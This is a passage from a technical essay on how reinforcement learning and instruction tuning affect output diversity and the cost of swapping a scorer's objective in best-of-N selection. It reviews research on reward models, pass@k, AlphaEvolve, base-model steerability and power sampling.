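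*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-N with any generator, but only in the sense that no other scorer would choose better from the same drafts.

### Agreement, indifference and opposition

How much training on an old objective hurts a new one depends on how the two are related. Under the optimum of KL-penalized training, each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(r_old/β). If the old and new scores follow a joint bell curve in the reference model, this shifts the average new score by

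Cov(r_old, r_new)/β

and leaves its spread unchanged. The covariance is positive if answers that score well on the old objective tend to score well on the new one, zero if the scores are unrelated, and negative if they conflict.

If training has raised the average old score by two standard deviations, the average new score moves by twice the correlation between the old and new scores. The table shows how this affects best-of-N, with scores in standard deviations above the reference model's average.

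| Correlation between old and new scores | Average new score after training | Best of 16 after training | Samples needed to match the reference model's best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (same objective) | +2 | 3.77 | 1 |
| +0.5 | +1 | 2.77 | 3 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 0 | 1.77 | 16 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.77 | about 210 |
| −1 (opposite objective) | −2 | −0.23 | about 7,000 |

The trained model in this table has not narrowed, since the spread of its scores is the same in every row. Swapping to an opposed objective takes a lot of compute because training has shifted the samples toward lower scores under the new objective. A method that restored the model's entropy without reversing that shift would help only a little.

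The theory predicts that narrowing makes an indifferent objective no harder to express, even without assuming a bell curve. If the two scores are statistically independent in the reference model, multiplying probabilities by any function of the old score doesn't change the distribution of the new score. In real training, however, few pairs of objectives are completely independent, and a weak KL penalty turns a slight preference into a strong one. Reinforcement learning can also favor one of two equally rewarded methods just because the model used it more often at the start, as in the example of factoring and completing the square. So narrowing most clearly harms objectives that the old reward had no reason to affect.

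The samples may have little variety left, but little is needed when the new objective favors the same outputs as the old one.

### Best-of-N on models that are already good at the task

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) compared best-of-32 on DeepSeek-Math-7B with best-of-32 on a version of the model trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. It tested both on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

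| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO, one answer | 36.2% | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| Before GRPO, best of 32 | 42.0% | 43.3% | 33.8% |
| After GRPO, one answer | 49.2% | 52.4% | 33.3% |
| After GRPO, best of 32 | 49.2% | 50.7% | 29.7% |

Selection raised the MATH500 score by about 6 points before GRPO but did not raise it afterward. On the other two tests, it made the GRPO model slightly worse. Ji and colleagues suggest that GRPO had already sharpened the model's predictions and reduced the diversity of its answers. In a related test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they drew eight answers to each of 100 problems. The duplicate-answer rate was 83.3 percent after GRPO, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model sampled at low temperature.

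These results provide little evidence about a change of objective. The scorer was the model's own likelihood, so best-of-32 returned the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Sharpening already concentrates the model's samples on such answers, so this scorer adds nothing on a sharpened model. A model that usually gets a problem right will also inevitably produce many duplicates, because all its correct answers are the same. A scorer that favored short or unusual solutions might have had more to choose from, but these experiments did not test one.

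Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran into the same lack of contrast in *REWARDBENCH 2*, which tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it selects answers. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests and had 113 reward models choose among them. They considered three stronger instruction-tuned generators, including Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, but a higher proportion of those models' answers were correct, which left less room for the choices of good and bad scorers to differ. They instead used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a weaker model that had been through SFT but not preference training.

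They did this because the stronger models did too well on these tasks for correctness to separate the scorers. Sixteen correct solutions may still differ in length, tone or method. The choice therefore shows that a scorer for correctness has less influence over a stronger generator, but not how much influence a scorer for another property would have.

More varied answers don't always help a scorer. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.2-3B model on instructions in the usual chat format. They then gave it 805 general requests, both in that format and as bare text, and had a reward model pick from up to 32 answers to each. Bare prompts had generally produced more varied answers in their other tests, but answers to the chat-format prompts won more often, however many answers the reward model chose from.

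The bare prompts probably did badly on the original model because they didn't match the chat format it had learned, not because variety itself lowers quality. Yun and colleagues trained another model on the same instructions without any chat formatting and prompted it with bare text. Its outputs were more varied than the chat-format model's on eight of nine tasks, and it also did better under best-of-N. An operator who loosens a prompt to get more variety may therefore lose quality that a differently trained model would have kept.

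### What pass@k leaves out

Much of the evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model comes from pass@k. This evidence is only indirect for objective swaps, because pass@k is usually measured on the objective the model was trained on and doesn't show whether the correct samples differ from one another. Olmo 3's gains from majority voting were also measured on the training objective.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) give an example of this blind spot in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on grade-school mathematics, once with GRPO and once with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes eight solutions to a problem and learns to imitate the shortest correct one. The table gives results on 100 new problems. The last column is the share of three-word sequences in a problem's correct solutions that are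 distinct.

| Training | Accuracy of a single answer | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.4% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 0.436 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 57.1% | 91.0% | 97.2% | 0.512 |

Pass@32 is almost the same for both models, but the GRPO model's correct solutions are 15 percent less varied. The gap was still 14 percent when Rath and colleagues cut all the solutions to the same length. Pass@32 therefore gives no reason to prefer either model, but a scorer for wording would have more varied correct solutions to choose from with the non-GRPO model.

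However, counting distinct word sequences reveals little about how many distinct approaches a model uses. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) uses a language model to group solutions by approach and measures how many approaches a model's samples cover. Every version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with RLVR covered fewer approaches than the base model, by four to seven times the standard deviation between repeated training runs. Some were trained with methods designed to preserve diversity, but none of these methods kept significantly more approaches than ordinary GRPO. The result held when a second language model did the grouping.

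This is the best available evidence that narrowing affects an indifferent objective. The training reward was the same for any correct approach, yet a scorer that favors a particular one now has fewer to choose from. The finding is also a reason to be cautious about methods such as UCPO, whose correct solutions contained more distinct mathematical expressions but did not necessarily use more approaches.

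The loss of diversity depends on what the reward checked. Among the RL-Zero models, Karouzos and colleagues found that the one rewarded for following format instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's diversity on average, while one rewarded for working code kept 88 percent. They suggest that more specific rewards remove more diversity. This pattern is plausible but not established, because they compared only a few models and those models learned different amounts.

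### Scorers that oppose what the model prefers

Values are a natural test of opposition because people want different ones and models lean toward some of them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. They gave 21 language models 60 everyday requests, and a judge based on GPT-4o classified the answers.

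In English, nearly all the models leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Sets of four ordinary samples included an answer with traditional values only 15 percent of the time, and one with survival values 30 percent of the time. The preferences of 15,000 people surveyed in five countries varied much more.

If every request had the same chance of a traditional answer, the 15 percent figure would mean about 4 percent per sample, and a scorer for traditional values would need about 74 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Drawing that many is possible but takes a lot of compute. The number needed will be lower for some requests and much higher for others. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relation between temperature and the range of values in the answers, so raising the temperature was not a dependable remedy.

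Zhang and colleagues got much better results when they asked for four responses representing diverse values, without saying which values. These sets included a traditional answer 60 percent of the time and a survival answer 53 percent of the time. Under the same assumption of equal chances, four such requests (sixteen answers) give about a 95 percent chance of at least one answer of a given kind. The models could evidently write these answers but seldom did unless asked for diverse values, much like the models that had stopped using certain openings in Countdown.

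The shortage also affects the scorer. When Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models these preferences from ordinary samples, methods including SFT, DPO and GRPO all worked poorly, because the samples included so few relevant choices. A reward model for traditional values would have the same problem if its training data came from such samples. These figures describe 21 finished models, so they don't show how much of the lean comes from post-training and how much from pretraining data.

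*REWARDBENCH 2* contains a more extreme case of opposition, though it was included for another purpose. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on reversed preferences, so that they favored worse answers. All the scorers chose from the same sets of sixteen answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT. Across the seven tests, the chosen answers averaged 56.4 points with the best scorer in this part of the study, 39.7 with a scorer whose benchmark result was close to chance, and 20.8 with the most thoroughly reversed one.

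Replacing the scorer cut the system's performance by nearly two-thirds without any change to the generator's weights, so SFT had not stopped an opposing objective from taking effect. But Malik and colleagues had picked this generator because its answers varied in quality, and it had no preference training or reinforcement learning. Bad answers are also an unusually easy target. A perfectly reversed scorer returns a correct answer only if all sixteen samples are correct. If the model solves a problem 90 percent of the time, that happens in 19 percent of batches. The model has to be right about 96 percent of the time for it to happen in half of them. An opposing objective that requires something specific and well made, such as a persuasive case for a view the model rarely defends, would be harder to satisfy.

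The same experiments show an advantage of selection over training, because a scorer that works poorly as a training reward can still work well in an objective swap. The scorer that chose best was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different post-trained model from the generator. When Malik and colleagues used that scorer as the reward for reinforcement learning on the Tulu model, the model's score on a separate set of tests rose only from 54.1 to 54.5. Several scorers built on Tulu models raised it to about 60.

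### Experiments that come close to a swap

The Transfer Q* method is the most direct attempt to optimize for a new reward using a model trained on an old one. It corrects for the old reward as it generates each token. In artificial tests, Chakraborty and colleagues, who developed the method, set some of the weights in a reward model's last layer to zero and used the altered version as the new objective. In more realistic tests, they took models that DPO had trained to match one reward model and steered them toward another. The old and new reward models were built on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B in one pair, and on Pythia-6.9B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in the other.

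Transfer Q* got the highest average reward in all these tests. In the artificial tests, it also beat a version of itself that applied the new reward without correcting for the old one. That supports the point that a naive swap leaves the old objective in place.

The size of the benefit is hard to judge. Chakraborty and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the SFT model scored 0 and Transfer Q* scored 1, which hides how large the difference was. They also measured the same reward that the method maximized, so answers that the reward model scored too highly would count as improvements. They had GPT-4 compare answers in the tests where the old and new rewards were the same, but reported the transfer tests only as reward scores. The old and new objectives were also not very different. Some tests paired a reward model with a copy that had some of its weights removed, and the Mistral and Gemma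 reward models were both meant to favor relevant, helpful and ethical answers. The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024.

The closest matched comparison of a generator before and after reinforcement learning comes from image generation. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained with a variant of GRPO to produce the right objects, counts, colors and positions. On 398 new prompts, several scorers picked from up to 32 images by the original model. The study kept the scorers separate from the judges in its main comparisons, used two kinds of automatic judge, and had people check the selected images.

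With a perfect scorer, the best of about eight images from the original model matched one image from the trained model. A practical scorer was also tested, a vision-language model that answered one yes-or-no question about each image. With that scorer, the best of 16 images from the original model fell short of a single image from the trained model by 9.3 percentage points. People who checked the images found a smaller gap, of 5.5 points in one round and 6.5 in another.

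The average combines two different results. On the four-fifths of prompts that didn't specify a position, best-of-16 did about as well as the trained model. The rest did specify one, such as one object to the left of another. For only 52 percent of these prompts did a person looking through eight of the original model's images find a correct one, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92 percent. Reinforcement learning had made correct positioning common where it had been rare, and selecting among the original model's images couldn't make up the difference.

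Bhatnagar's results also show that the outcome of such a comparison can depend on the judge. An automatic judge similar to the training reward exaggerated the trained model's lead. In the first round, it measured almost twice the gap that people did. A judge similar to the scorer found no gap, because it accepted more of the scorer's mistakes. Any test of objective swaps will have this problem, since a new objective usually has no established judge.

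Bhatnagar changed the scorer several times, but every scorer selected images for how well they matched the prompt, so the objective stayed close to the one that reinforcement learning had rewarded. No published experiment seems to have compared matched base and post-trained language models using scorers whose objectives are aligned with, unrelated to and opposed to the training objective. Such an experiment would draw the same number of samples from each model, use each scorer to select among them, and have people or an unrelated judge rate the selected samples on both the new objective and general quality. Without it, the claim that narrowing prevents swapping objectives rests on diversity measurements, pass@k and theory.

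### Selection in many rounds

The best counterexample to the argument is a system that selects repeatedly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses post-trained Gemini models to improve computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks promising earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
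2. A Gemini model proposes changes.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the changed program.
4. The system adds the new program to the database if it is good enough to be useful later.

Changing the evaluator and the problem description gives AlphaEvolve a new objective without changing the model's weights. Google DeepMind has used it to schedule jobs in data centers, speed up the software that trains Gemini, and search for mathematical constructions. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth.

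The first premise of the argument doesn't hold for repeated search. Each round can return only what the generator sampled in that round, but the scorer's choices go into the next prompt and change what the generator samples next. A generator that produces a narrow range of outputs for any one prompt can therefore still reach very different outputs over many rounds. Suppose a program needs ten improvements, and each draft has a 10 percent chance of making the next one. If the improvements are independent, a single draft has a one in ten billion chance of making all ten, so best-of-N is impractical. If the system keeps each improvement and builds on it, each takes about ten drafts, or about 100 in total.

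Google DeepMind's own tests support this explanation. When the researchers removed the evolutionary part and gave the model the same starting program every time, the system did worse on both problems they tried.

The method needs an evaluator whose score rises with partial progress. If the score changed only once all ten improvements were in place, the search would have nothing to build on and would do no better than a single round. Repetition also gives the evaluator's mistakes more influence, because a program it overrates can become the starting point for many others.

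AlphaEvolve's successes don't cover all three relationships between objectives, either. Faster code and better mathematical constructions mostly agree with what a coding model learned in training or are unrelated to it, and neither requires something that post-training taught the model to avoid. Gemini also reads a description of the problem, so the evaluator isn't its only source of information about the goal.

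When a model can pursue an objective but rarely does so unprompted, the loop can help in a way that a single round can't. Once the scorer has found one suitable answer, even a mediocre one, the next prompt can include it. The generator's ability to follow examples may then matter more than the variety of its first drafts.

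## Are base models more neutral between objectives?

People who call a base model neutral may mean any of three things. A model has breadth if it gives a fair amount of probability to many kinds of answer. It is steerable if a prompt can move it toward any kind the user wants. It is free of leanings if, without that prompting, it doesn't favor one kind over another.

Suppose a model writes letters to a newspaper about a proposed bridge toll, and 80 percent of them oppose the toll while 20 percent support it. The model has breadth but leans toward opposition. For a 95 percent chance of at least one suitable letter, a scorer that favors opposition needs two samples and one that favors support needs 14. If describing the author as the head of a bus riders' group raises the share of supporting letters to 90 percent, the model is also steerable, and the scorer that favors support then needs only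 two samples. A model that writes only opposing letters unless asked for a supporting one, and always complies when asked, is steerable but has no breadth.

With a fixed prompt, a generator is neutral between objectives only if its outputs are varied and not strongly skewed toward any one objective. If the operator can change the prompt along with the scorer, steerability can make up for outputs that are narrow and skewed.

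### A predictor that can imitate anyone

*Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), makes the best-known argument that base models are neutral between objectives. janus argues that a network trained only to predict text is more like a law of physics than like the system with its own goal that most earlier writing about advanced AI had assumed. A law of physics applies equally to people with opposite aims. Similarly, the characters in the network's text may have goals, but the network would continue a story about the hero's rival as readily as one about the hero.

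janus calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The thesis combines Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with the assumption that an agent's behavior is predictable in principle. A strong predictor isn't restricted to imitating strong agents, since predicting chess games well includes predicting beginners' mistakes. The essay's picture applies only insofar as the model is "inner-aligned", meaning that training has produced a network that really does aim at prediction and not at something else it picked up along the way.

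Even if that condition holds, the thesis supports only steerability. The prompt does much of the work of specifying the agent, which explains how one network can serve many objectives, but it doesn't follow that all objectives take the same number of samples. When a prompt is ambiguous, a good predictor has to allow for different writers:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(writer | prompt) · P(answer | writer, prompt),

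where the sum runs over kinds of writer. A prompt that says only "letter to the newspaper" leaves the predictor with the mix of letter writers in its training text. If four in five of them oppose tolls, four in five of its letters will too, and a better predictor would match that proportion more closely. Perfect prediction therefore reproduces the leanings of the text. Naming the writer changes the weights in the sum, which is what makes the model steerable.

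### Random numbers, games and poems

Breadth is easiest to test on tasks that call for unpredictable answers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three came from the Tulu 3 project (one trained with SFT, one with DPO and one with the full recipe), and the fourth was Meta's own.

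Each model answered 1,500 requests for a random whole number from 0 to 10. By a standard statistical measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's, or more, and Meta's version answered 7 most of the time. Adjusting the temperature to account for the difference in entropy didn't fix this unevenness. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. The larger base model's answers were less even than the smaller one's, so scale didn't make it more neutral.

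When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, all of them came closer to an even spread, and three of the four large post-trained models did better than the base model by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence of ten has no repeats only about 0.15 percent of the time. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models, as it is for truly random sequences, but zero for every post-trained model. Avoiding repeats is a mistake in random sampling, but it is useful to an operator who wants different candidates and may be part of why list prompts work.

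West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against an opponent that could read their next-token probabilities and always searched the most likely of seven places. A player who chose evenly at random would escape 86 percent of the time. The large base model escaped 76 percent of the time, the Tulu model trained with SFT 53 percent and Meta's version 31 percent. The base models also did best at rock-paper-scissors, although they typically gave their most likely move a probability of about one-half instead of one-third. The large base model lost 49 percent of its rounds to a similar opponent and won 34 percent. These results fit the base models' lead on pass@k with many samples. Base models have more breadth than their trained versions, but they still favor some options over others.

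The poetry test comes closest to an objective swap, because people judged the same poems by different criteria. Three of the large models (the base model, the full Tulu 3 model and Meta's version) each supplied five short poems on each of four topics. People then compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, which would have about a 1 in 81 chance of happening if the three models were equally good. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it won on overall preference for only one topic. The best generator therefore depended on the criterion, and the base model was a good source of poems for a scorer of originality but not for a scorer of pleasantness.

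### Steering by example

A prompt can convey an objective by describing it or by giving examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) tested how well models follow examples that they could not have predicted. For instance, a prompt might contain one person's answers to several survey questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. Those answers are new information that has to override the model's prior expectations. When a prompt instead shows a few translations before asking for another, the examples only bring out an ability that the model already has.

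The researchers assembled more than 90 tasks of this kind. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), and gave each instruction-tuned model the best of three prompt formats. The table counts how often instruction tuning made a statistically clear difference. The published counts in the first and last rows add up to one less than the total.

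| Measure | Comparisons | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by example, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steering by example, loss on free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Ordinary capability tests, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Instruction tuning therefore made models harder to steer by example without making them less capable in general. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a particular person would prefer, a task close to what instruction tuning trains for.

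Accuracy counts only a model's top choice, so it misses much of the change caused by instruction tuning. Loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the actual answer, and best-of-N depends on such probabilities. On five multiple-choice tasks held out for testing, average accuracy after instruction tuning was only about 1 percent lower, but average loss more than doubled. One of these tasks used individuals' answers to the World Values Survey. Gemma 3's accuracy on it fell from 42.1 to 40.4 percent, while the typical probability it gave to a person's real answer (the geometric mean) fell from 22 percent to less than 2 percent. For Llama 3.1, that probability fell only from 21 to 17 percent, so the damage varies greatly between models.

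Sorensen and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to override, or may train too heavily on tasks with a single right answer. Either would be a problem for a system that puts the scorer's earlier choices into the next prompt, as AlphaEvolve does. Results on capability tests suggest that the problem would be smaller for programs than for something like a particular person's taste.

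### How many of the answers are usable?

A wide range of answers helps a scorer only if the answers are usable. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks with many valid answers each, where a program could check whether an answer was valid, and drew 100 outputs per task from each model. The table shows the average number of distinct valid outputs. Spectrum tuning is the researchers' own training method.

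| Generator | Description only | Three examples only | Description and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum tuning, from the base model | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
| Spectrum tuning, from the instruction-tuned model | 33.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

When prompted with only a description of the task, the base models produced valid outputs less than 20 percent of the time and gave a scorer about half as many distinct answers as the instruction-tuned models did. When the prompt also included examples, they gave about twice as many as the instruction-tuned models. Whether a base model offers more distinct answers therefore depends on the prompt. Format caused a similar problem on Countdown, where a lightly trained checkpoint covered more solutions than the base model. The table counts answers with different wording as distinct,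 so it may overstate how many substantively different answers a scorer can choose from.

The pattern held when people judged validity. On two sets of open-ended chat requests, the base version of Gemma 3 was given four example conversations before each request. More than 40 percent of its answers were valid. That was a smaller share than for the instruction-tuned version, but the base version produced more distinct valid answers.

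Spectrum tuning is a form of SFT. Each training text contains a shuffled series of outputs from the same source, such as one person's ratings or a set of interchangeable poems. Four fifths of the time, a task description comes before the outputs. The model is trained to predict only the outputs. When it has only the description, it does best by spreading its probability over every output that fits, and after the first output, by adjusting to the ones it has already seen.

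On the held-out multiple-choice tasks, spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. They kept roughly the base models' general abilities but usually scored below the instruction-tuned versions, and they often failed to follow exact requirements such as answering in five words.

These results show that fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model and can reverse much of the narrowing caused by earlier instruction tuning. When Sorensen and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned weights, the number of distinct valid answers to a bare description rose from 11.7 to 33.4, close to the result from the base model. The instruction-tuned model must have kept much of what it needed to write the missing answers. An operator could train a generator this way once and then swap scorers freely.

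### Sharpening the base model's own preferences

If a base model had no preferences among its answers, making it follow those preferences more closely would accomplish nothing. In fact, it raises accuracy a great deal. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, introduced a method called power sampling, which aims to draw answers from

p_α(y) ∝ p(y)^α,

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer y, and α is greater than 1. They used α = 4. If one answer is twice as likely as another under the base model, it is 16 times as likely under this distribution.

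Lowering the temperature does something similar to each token, but it ignores where the token leads. Suppose one first token leads to a single answer, which has probability 0.4, and another leads to two answers, which have probability 0.3 each. A temperature of 1/4 raises the tokens' total probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, to the fourth power, so the model picks the second token 84 percent of the time. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so it picks the first token, which leads to the most likely answer, 61 percent of the time.

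Computing p_α directly is infeasible because it requires summing p(y)^α over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate it by rewriting. Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it tries ten rewrites, each time picking a random point in the text so far and replacing everything from there on. It always keeps a rewrite that scores better on p_α than the current text, after correcting for how likely the model is to write each version, and it sometimes keeps a worse one. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, including a version trained with GRPO on mathematics problems.

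| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. A low temperature alone gave more than half of the improvement on MATH500. On the same benchmark, with a related model trained for mathematics, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1. It generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made power sampling up to 12.6 times faster by rewriting text only near high-entropy tokens.

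Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation for these gains. They found that the rewriting procedure, at high α, behaves much like a simple search for likelier text and doesn't explore the distribution it is meant to sample from. In a faster version of power sampling that extends many drafts in parallel, they found that the final drafts descended from only a few early ones. They then had the model generate 16 drafts at low temperature, and every 64 tokens they kept the four likeliest and copied them. On MATH500, this scored 70.0 percent with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, compared with 70.6 percent for the fast power sampler and 63.1 percent for low temperature alone. Their accuracy comparison didn't include Karan and Du's original procedure.

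They then trained models to match p_α directly, which avoids the problems of approximate sampling. With the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, this gave the best results of any method they tried. With the base model, the answers collapsed into very short ones. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so ranking by probability favors short answers, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes this effect much stronger. The approximate samplers worked on the base model partly because they didn't fully match p_α.

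The critique changes the explanation of why power sampling works, but it doesn't challenge the finding that a base model's more likely answers are more often correct. That finding shows that the base model has competence that ordinary sampling doesn't use. It also means the base model ranks answers before anyone gives it a reward.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, make the connection to rewards exact. If the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, the optimum of training with a KL penalty is

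ref(y) · exp(log ref(y)/β) / Z = ref(y)^(1 + 1/β) / Z.

This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. Sharpening a base model is therefore equivalent to training it with its own log-probability as the reward. Tomihari and Sato also prove that, as α increases, the average of any other reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the log-probability. Sharpening therefore raises the average reward when the covariance is positive and lowers it when the covariance is negative. They confirmed this on MATH500 with artificial rewards, where the gain from power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance. As a control, they sharpened a network with random weights. The network assigned higher probability to the resulting answers, but none were correct.

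The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows how sharpening makes an objective swap harder. The base model gives the answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With α = 4, these become 0.941, 0.059 and 0.0007. If the new scorer favors C, it then takes about 4,100 samples to have a 95 percent chance of drawing C at least once, compared with 29 from the unsharpened model, even though no one has trained the model on any preference.

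Adding an outside reward does not remove the base model's ranking. Guo and colleagues mention a method that combines the power distribution with such a reward. If the reward multiplies C's probability by e⁵, as in the earlier example with β = 0.2, C ends up with 94 percent of the total starting from the ordinary base model, but only about 10 percent starting from the sharpened one. Sharpening's advantage over training is that an operator can turn it off. Talwar and colleagues also found that mild sharpening (α = 1.5) increased pass@k at large k for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, while stronger sharpening reduced it.

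### Leanings in the training text

A base model's ranking comes from the text it learned to predict, and that text doesn't represent everyone equally. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to US opinion poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. The base models' answers were closest to those of groups such as lower-income people and political moderates. Training on human feedback changed this leaning, and those models' answers were closer to those of liberal and well-educated people.

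Newer base models reproduce the spread of human opinion much better than their instruction-tuned versions do. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the models' answers and real distributions on seven datasets, where zero means the two match. On GlobalOQA, a set of international survey questions, the distance was 0.09 to 0.11 for the three base models and 0.16 to 0.27 for the instruction-tuned ones. The base model was closer in 20 of the 21 comparisons, all except Llama 3.1 on an artificial task about random draws.

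A model that matches a divided population has breadth, because it gives some probability to minority views, but it also reproduces the majority's leaning. If 90 percent of respondents chose one option, a model that matched them perfectly would need 29 samples for a 95 percent chance of producing a different answer at least once. The comparison also left out answers that didn't fit the question, which made up about half of the base models' probability.

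The label "base model" has also become less informative. Developers now often mix instructions, answered questions and worked reasoning into the last phase of pretraining, so a base model may have learned some of an assistant's habits before post-training begins. The Olmo 3 base model's refusals after the opening "I'm sorry" suggest this, and the "chicken" experiment showed how directly training text can create such habits. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version therefore measures only what the later training added, and is little help in predicting how either would compare with a model that had never seen an assistant's answers.

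### Stating the objective in the prompt

An operator can tell a post-trained model what to aim for, an advantage that measures of diversity don't capture. Someone who wants letters in favor of the bridge toll can ask for them. When Sorensen and colleagues gave models only a description, instruction-tuned models gave valid answers more than 70 percent of the time, and base models less than 20 percent. A request can also bring out answers that a model rarely gives by default, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues found when they asked for responses with diverse values.

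An instruction changes which answers the model samples. If it raises the share of suitable answers from 1 percent to 50 percent, the operator needs five samples instead of about 300 for a 95 percent chance of getting at least one suitable answer. The scorer can then pick the best of the suitable answers. For an objective that fits in a sentence, instructing the model is usually easier than switching to a base model.

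Instructions work less well when an objective is hard to put into words. A person who wants emails in her own style may not be able to describe that style, but she can supply twenty old emails. The evidence favors base or spectrum-tuned models for this, because instruction tuning made models worse at adjusting to such examples. Other objectives depend on something the model can't judge from a description, such as how fast a program runs on a particular machine, so they need a scorer whichever model generates the outputs. If an instruction conflicts with what post-training taught the model to avoid, the model may also refuse or soften its answer.

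Base models also have disadvantages. Suppose 20 percent of a base model's answers are valid, compared with 70 percent of a post-trained model's. Sixteen samples would then include about three usable answers from the base model and eleven from the post-trained one. The operator can draw more samples from the base model, but a larger batch also contains more bad answers that the scorer might overrate. Examples in the prompt reduce the problem, but someone has to find or write them for each new objective. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that companies often restrict access to the base versions of their models, so an operator may have no base model to use. West and Potts argue for the value of base models but don't recommend making large, untested ones generally available.
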